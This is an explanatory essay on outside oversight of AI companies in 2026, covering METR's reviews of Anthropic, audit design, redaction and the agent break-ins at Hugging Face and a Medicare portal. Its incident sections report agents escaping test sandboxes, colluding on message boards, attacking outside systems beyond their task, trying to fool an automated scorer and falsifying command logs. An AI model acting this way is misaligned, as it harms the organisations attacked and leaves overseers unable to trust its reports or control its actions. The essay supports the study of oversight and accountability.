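METR's October 2026 review shows what outsiders can add even without working inside an AI company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals it had not intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

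The claim under review was that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Anthropic supported it with eight narrower claims, most of which fall into three groups:

- **Limited ability:** the models probably could not do much serious harm while hiding what they were doing.
- **Good behaviour:** severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic had failed to notice, was very unlikely.
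- **Safeguards:** monitoring and other controls would probably stop harm from the faults that Anthropic knew about, or from faults that appeared only in certain situations.

The safeguards provided the weakest support in the worst case, in which a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Anthropic thought they were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

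The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new arrangements, so they did not have employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter its conclusions.

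Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess agreed that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

That is much weaker than an endorsement of Anthropic's whole argument. METR's verdict depends on the model not yet being capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic intends each new model to be more capable, so later models would need another review. METR's review also appeared three months after the date it covered.

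Reading the internal version of the report made METR more worried about Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. METR could warn readers of the public version about this, but those readers could not see the examples and judge their seriousness for themselves.

An earlier review had a more visible effect on the company's work. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. The claim relied partly on a survey of how people at the company used its models. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because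 its own tests supported it, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a whole field also supported it.

Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what METR had thought of the first version. If METR had published only the updated review, the company's mistakes would have disappeared from the public record.

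### Who decides what the public may read

METR got more access to Anthropic in the autumn but had to leave out more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In October, by contrast, Anthropic had held a veto but removed nothing, probably in part because the reviewers had seen so little.

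Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions can serve safety as well as Anthropic's commercial interests, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a less careful rival catch up, which could make a catastrophe more likely. However, outsiders need evidence about the speed of research to judge whether development is getting out of control. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's choice among them.

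METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, if the worst evidence were removed from a report, readers could think METR had found nothing wrong.

A companion review shows how much wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of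 Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was literally true, since a factor of 1.97 is below two. A factor of 1.3 would also have made it true, but would mean something very different to someone watching for runaway progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

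In both the monitoring and the research cases, Anthropic's position looked weaker to people who had read the private version, which is why someone outside the company should compare the two versions. The difference does not show that Anthropic chose its redactions to flatter itself, since any company would want to keep its security weaknesses and research speed confidential.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo forbid redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That rule is hard to enforce if OpenAI alone decides what is confidential, because a sentence can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee can compare it with the redacted version and press the company to act, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

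A regulator would be a more independent recipient. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, but only where confidentiality agreements allow. A company that negotiates a strict enough agreement with its evaluator may therefore limit what the public and the regulator can read.

### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to clarify what an auditor checked when a company is described as "independently audited". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

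1. **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI generally.
2. **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
3. **Level 3** would take still fewer of the company's assurances for granted. Nobody can yet carry out such an audit, for both technical and organisational reasons.
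4. **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is also out of reach for now.

METR's October review relied on a document Anthropic wrote, so it belongs near the bottom of this scale. METR's later access at Anthropic looks closer to level 2, but Transluce's pilot, which covers one set of tests for six weeks, does not. None of the three could rule out that a company was hiding something important, which is what a suspicious reader would care about most.

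The levels are part of a larger design in which auditors would judge a company's practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. An audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company's computers, staff and decisions as well as individual models, since a safe model could still be stolen.

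They would also state the conditions under which their conclusions held, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. METR, for example, might say that its October verdict held only while Anthropic's models stayed below a certain level of ability. Once Anthropic released a model above that level, the verdict would lapse and the company could no longer cite it.

The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing. They also know better than almost anyone what companies currently withhold. The paper proposes checks on auditors, such as accreditation and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards.

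### How much access an audit needs

Companies resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. An auditor who lacks access might compensate by asking the model more questions or using more computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much these substitutes can make up for missing access.

A neural network processes information in a series of layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In each experiment, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. The most restricted probes received only the audited model's final answers. Some also received the numerical scores behind the answers, and others received the scores and one or more hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers also varied the number of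 queries and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power, and recorded the best result for each combination.

Goyal and colleagues use the term "level curve" for a set of combinations that give equally good results. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor with 100 queries and no access to hidden layers was as accurate as one with 40 queries and access to one layer. A company that wanted to protect its model's internals could offer the 60 extra queries instead of access to the layer. If no number of extra queries made up for the missing layer, the auditor would have to insist on access.

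| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detecting when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early hidden layers |
| Detecting lies | Four open language models, from Mistral 24B to Qwen 72B | Access to the first hidden layer; more queries and a larger probe helped modestly |

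The second task is the most relevant to an auditor who does not trust the company. A developer that swaps one answer for another is manipulating the evidence, and Goyal and colleagues found that catching this depended on the auditor's access. They also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

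More access did not always help. When the lie detectors were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training data, access to extra layers sometimes did not improve detection, while a larger probe still did. This matters for catastrophic risk because an auditor may have no examples of the deception it most needs to find.

The results don't show how much access METR or Apollo needs. The classifiers were tiny compared with a frontier model, and the experiments tested access only to the model's internals. They did not test access to training records, incident logs or conversations with staff, which are the main things an auditor gains by working inside a company. Auditors with better methods might also learn more from the same access. Still, the experiments are a good reason to base each auditor's access on the question they have to answer, instead of giving every auditor the same access.

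### When the audited company pays

Access does little good if the auditor is reluctant to report what it finds. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

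METR's reviews are some evidence against this. METR twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic later gave it more access. But each time METR also agreed that the risk was low. That judgment may have been right, but outsiders who cannot see the evidence have no good way to check. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. METR can read, test and, within limits, publish, but it cannot order a change, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. If a published review showed that Anthropic had broken its own safety framework, California's Attorney General could act on it under SB 53.

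An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a more familiar conflict of interest, because a harsh report may lose it the next contract. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and workspace, and Transluce hopes for a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027. Losing access could matter as much as losing a fee to an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing inside AI companies. The White House accord's December 31 deadline for hiring an external auditor may also lead some companies to choose whoever is available and agreeable.

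The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

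The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly left 240 plants under the usual system and put the other 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings proved accurate earned more.

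Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' average emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. This is strong evidence that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution correctly but had lacked a reason to report it accurately.

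The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A reform that copied only the central fund, for example, might achieve much less. Two other differences limit how far the results apply to AI.

An engineer could return to a chimney and measure it again against a fixed legal limit, but no comparable measurement exists for whether a model is secretly misaligned, and two honest experts could disagree about it. Some parts of an AI audit are more like a chimney reading, such as whether monitoring was switched on, how many incidents a log contains, or whether a company ran the tests it says it ran. A second auditor could recheck a random sample of these.

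The second difference is that Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters, so a truthful report gave a plant a reason to change. A truthful AI audit may go only to the company's board. Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and few evaluators are qualified to audit them. A central fund that all the developers paid into would be easier to copy. Developers could then no longer threaten to withhold an auditor's fee, but they could still threaten to withdraw access unless auditors had a legal right to it.

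### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

Some proposals would give companies a stronger reason to accept outside oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that governments license private bodies to set standards for developers and check that they follow them. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. If the government revoked a negligent body's licence, the developers under it would lose that protection. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, similarly offered certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage.

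Supporters argue that specialised private bodies could hire experts and update their rules faster than a legislature. They also argue that legal protection would persuade companies to accept rules they would refuse if the only reward were a better reputation. Companies would have a standard to follow, whereas now they have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable.

One objection is that this bargain could leave victims without compensation. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the patients could not sue the developer, only the criminal, who might be abroad or have no money. The developer would also have less reason to take precautions the standard did not require. Since standards lag behind the technology, a company could keep its legal protection while ignoring a danger its own staff had just discovered.

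The Gujarat pollution audits suggest another objection. If several private bodies competed for developers' business, each would have a reason to be lenient, and their approval would be worth far more to a client than a clean pollution report. The threat of losing a licence might restrain them, but only if the government could detect leniency before something went wrong. To do that, it would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to save it from hiring.

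The trade looks somewhat better for catastrophic risk than for ordinary harm. A company worth $100 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could not pay for most of it, so the threat of lawsuits already gives it too little reason to prevent such damage. Oversight that reduced the danger might be worth more than the lost deterrence. But Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, so it would not have changed the companies' liability for the summer's break-ins, in which the developers' own models escaped from tests.

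A more limited arrangement could encourage scrutiny by protecting people who look for dangers, while keeping developers liable if they fail to deal with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. This would do less to persuade a reluctant company to let auditors in, so a government that wanted every frontier developer audited would probably have to require audits by law.

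## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: who was told, and when

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, committed the break-ins of summer 2026. Many of the agents had been taking hacking tests, but nobody had told them to attack outsiders. The two cases with the fullest public record both involve OpenAI, and in both, people were slow to learn of the break-in.

### Hugging Face

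In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. They escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. According to the technical report it published on August 26, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were doing the same thing, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert on July 5 showed that agents had gained administrator control of the shared software they were using to pass messages. OpenAI took that software offline, rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests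 on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood what the messages meant.

On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents had used. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws to each other, but they had no equally established way to report an agent that had got out of control. Later that month, according to The Decoder, METR was still urging AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

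Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. A new alert inside OpenAI on July 19 started an investigation, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared evidence that day, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

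In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would have taken this to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. The July 19 alert was internal, but it concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face's post. IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* repeats an account from Reuters' sources that the company had not known about the attack until Hugging Face's post. The dates in OpenAI's August report largely support that account.

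### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began earlier but took much longer to become public. On June 19, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

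OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after a review of "billions" of past training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

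| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 11–13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI connected its agents to it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public learned of it | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | September 24 |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Australia's prime minister |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, and that three other government systems may have been compromised. Kobie (2026),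 in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious about the delay.

OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in 83 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had no record of the break-in, and only better monitoring could have helped. It then held the information for at least 29 more days. It may have spent some of that time working out what the agent had done, but a one-line warning would have let Services Australia start checking its own logs.

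The email's wording may also have contributed to the delay. It described a "security vulnerability" and how a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". It disclosed only further down that the model had used this access to read internal files. An official sorting through tips from the public could easily have taken it for an ordinary bug report. The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. The public learned of the breach about five days after the prime minister's office did.

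### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between July 30 and September 9. Its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and Google confirmed one in September, according to The Indian Express.

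Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The order suggests that Hugging Face's post led to the later disclosures, with one company's admission prompting the next company to check its records, or reporters to ask questions. The problem was already known before then. The Decoder notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

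### What METR found at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate its agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke at some length with nine researchers. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted for one another.

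Without its second and third visits, METR would have had only the records OpenAI first selected. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in a draft, OpenAI handed over nearly 1,200 records, some of them duplicates, which it found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. METR could then check that it had the great majority of the relevant activity.

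METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, partly because they thought it would help the other agents. Two findings went beyond OpenAI's account or were hard to reconcile with it.

OpenAI said in July that its models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. That motive is more worrying for anyone who relies on automated checks to supervise AI, because locking away the answers would prevent an agent from copying them but wouldn't keep it from trying to defeat the check.

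At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained places where an agent had falsified the record of a command it had run. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI says in its report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI keeps other records that the agents did not reach. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not raise the point beforehand.

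METR acknowledged that there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the work, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise.

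OpenAI also limited METR to examining events from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the first message boards in May and a second break-in on July 19, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says it chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened on July 13. But some of the agents active on July 19 ran on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product. OpenAI stresses that this was a distinct model with different later training. An outside opinion on that claim would have been useful to future customers, but METR could not give one.

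The terms also excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had already recorded the Medicare break-in by METR's last visit, on August 15 and 16. Fortune (2026) also noted the narrow dates in its coverage of the two reports.

### Did any law require a report?

Neither the Hugging Face case nor the Medicare case came to light through a report required by an AI law. Because nobody was hurt, the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold for loss of control. The law's clause on models that deceive their developer to get around controls is the closest fit, but METR's evidence on whether it applies is mixed. In favor of applying it, the agents falsified records in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a human. The state would also have to show that the deception materially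 increased catastrophic risk.

The Medicare break-in also injured nobody, so it was probably not covered by the law for the same reason. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, counting from August 12, it would have expired on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. Even a report filed on time might not have helped Australia, because SB 53 does not list foreign governments, or the organisation whose system an agent broke into, among the parties California may share it with.

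In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models in testing, though the Commission's inquiries may settle this. Neither California nor the EU publishes individual incident reports, so outsiders can't infer from the absence of a published report that a company failed to file one. This drawback of confidential reporting is most serious when a victim is waiting for news.

A bill in the US Congress would leave much the same gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill would require developers to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test. The draft dates from July 13, before the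 attack became public, which may explain the mismatch.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments then turned to older laws. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The office wrote that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the company had used it only internally. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

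The suit, brought under unfair-competition and nuisance law, alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta's office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

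The complaint's most revealing allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI had by then been publishing accounts of its agents' misbehaviour for months, and Fortune had counted 19 cases by mid-October. Readers of these accounts could not have known that they covered only about a third of the total. Some of the unpublished cases may have been trivial or still under review, but the public learned of them only through a state investigation.

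*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which describes OpenAI's response to the subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. No court has yet tested either account.

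The fines may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing credits METR used in its six days of analysis. A court could count violations very differently, and Bonta also seeks restitution and the surrender of profits. His request for orders that would change how OpenAI runs its tests probably matters most to the company.

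### Does publicity make companies more candid?

The case that publicity helps begins with Hugging Face, which went public before it knew who had attacked it. Within five days, OpenAI had named itself. OpenAI then widened its review to other activity by its models, and a retrospective review of this kind uncovered the Medicare break-in. OpenAI might have carried out the same review without public pressure, but it had not done so after seeing warnings in May, June and early July.

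Publicity can also lead companies to write less down. OpenAI's technical report set out the alerts of June 27 and July 5, and less than three months later California accused the company of ignoring obvious signs in those same weeks. A rival's lawyers could reasonably advise against publishing such a detailed timeline. METR admits in a footnote that it knew its own report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but because it needed an invitation, it may have chosen gentler words than an investigator with a legal right to enter would have.

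Whether a company discloses a break-in depends partly on what it is punished for. A penalty for the break-in gives it a reason to hide the next one, while a penalty for telling the victim late, or for publishing only 27 of more than 80 cases, gives it a reason to disclose. California's suit challenges both OpenAI's testing and its public statements, so other developers may conclude from it either that they should hide break-ins or that they should disclose them. Some industries avoid part of this problem by accepting confidential reports of near misses. That could work when an alarm stopped the agent in time, but an organisation whose system an agent has entered needs to know immediately, whatever the public is told later.

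Australia's response so far includes a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and Information Age expects the breach to strengthen the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. A deadline for telling victims would have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI held the information. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and could even lengthen such delays in future, because a company that never searches its old test runs has nothing to report. OpenAI searched billions of runs and now has the worst published record of any developer. Unless a law also requires companies to search, the developer with the cleanest record may simply have searched the least.

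## The cryptography findings: when publication can do harm

A prompt, full report would have helped the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into. But by the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and most other internet traffic. Publishing these secret findings in full would have helped attackers, and neither company could repair the weaknesses for everyone else.

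### What the companies confirmed and what reporters found

The first official warning came on December 2, when the NSA told owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers that could one day break much of the older cryptography. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It did not name those systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The NSA and two other federal offices added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call to switch.

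A day later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

The companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, confirmed the findings but did not mention a request or a pause. A Reuters story the next day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added Google to the Times' list of companies that had stopped.

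| Question | Joint statement | Press reports citing unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Who found something? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models | Google also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress |
| When? | "In recent months" | Talks with the government began in the summer |
| Did the NSA ask for a pause? | No mention | Yes |
| Did research stop? | No mention | At Anthropic in October, at Google in November and at OpenAI on an unknown date |
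| What restrictions apply? | Limited access to the findings, tighter security and more safeguards on models | The NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant results |

The evidence for the request is fairly strong, because several news organisations reported it and nobody involved has denied it. But VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended its proposed restrictions as formal rules, or who would enforce them.

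The two companies also differed in tone. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed and "who sees what when". Yet OpenAI also signed the joint statement, which endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. It is odd for companies that had willingly stopped to endorse that argument.

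### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers handle dangerous knowledge through a routine called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells its maker privately. The two agree on a publication date, or the finder sets one. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker issues a fix in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it, then publishes the technical details. The deadline matters because a maker that could keep a flaw secret forever might never fix it.

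The routine can work even when many companies share a flaw. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He told the main software makers, who worked in secret for months and released their fixes on the same day in July. The details leaked about two weeks later, before Kaminsky had planned to present them, but by then users could protect themselves by installing the fixes.

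Coordinated disclosure works well for some findings about AI because somebody owns the faulty product and can change it. If a researcher discovers a phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards, the developer can block the phrase. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can repair it.

Nobody owns a mathematical method in that way. Post-quantum standards can replace the weak cryptography, and the joint statement says the new weaknesses do not affect those standards. But every bank, phone maker and government office has to install them in its own systems, some of which are old or hard to reach. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what is wrong, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would expire long before most other organisations were ready.

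Messages that an enemy has already recorded are even harder to protect, because installing better cryptography later does not secure existing copies. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it later.

Reports on a model's own dangerous abilities can pose the same problem. Suppose a researcher finds a reliable way to get help with a biological weapon from a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall those weights, so a detailed report would remain useful to an attacker for as long as copies of the model existed.

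The harm from publication also depends on whether anyone relies on the broken system. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed method for digital signatures and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected a system in use, so publishing them gave the designers of new standards a useful warning with little benefit to attackers. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the craft of breaking codes, because the world was still choosing replacement standards.

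### How long should the secret last?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about how to attack systems still in use. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports responsible disclosure and closer cooperation with security agencies. She objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so a pause leaves defenders with less reason to trust the methods they are about to adopt. She also argues that nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on them.

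The case supports her on rediscovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could probably do so too. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures applied to codebreaking, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough, because the lead in cryptography may differ from the general lead in AI.

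Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which covers the July findings, explains that outsiders can easily check an attack that runs in a few hours by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. A subtler speed-up takes experts to verify, even with a machine-checked proof, because a person still has to judge whether the proof covers the right claim. If only the NSA and a few employees may see a result, an error in it could lead thousands of organisations to do expensive and unnecessary work.

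The best argument for longer secrecy is that defenders need years, while a capable attacker with the method might need days. Even a vague description could save an attacker most of the effort, because an AI model can search quickly once somebody tells it where to look. This also helps explain why the NSA would want to pause research as well as publication. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would keep the companies from producing more results that could be stolen.

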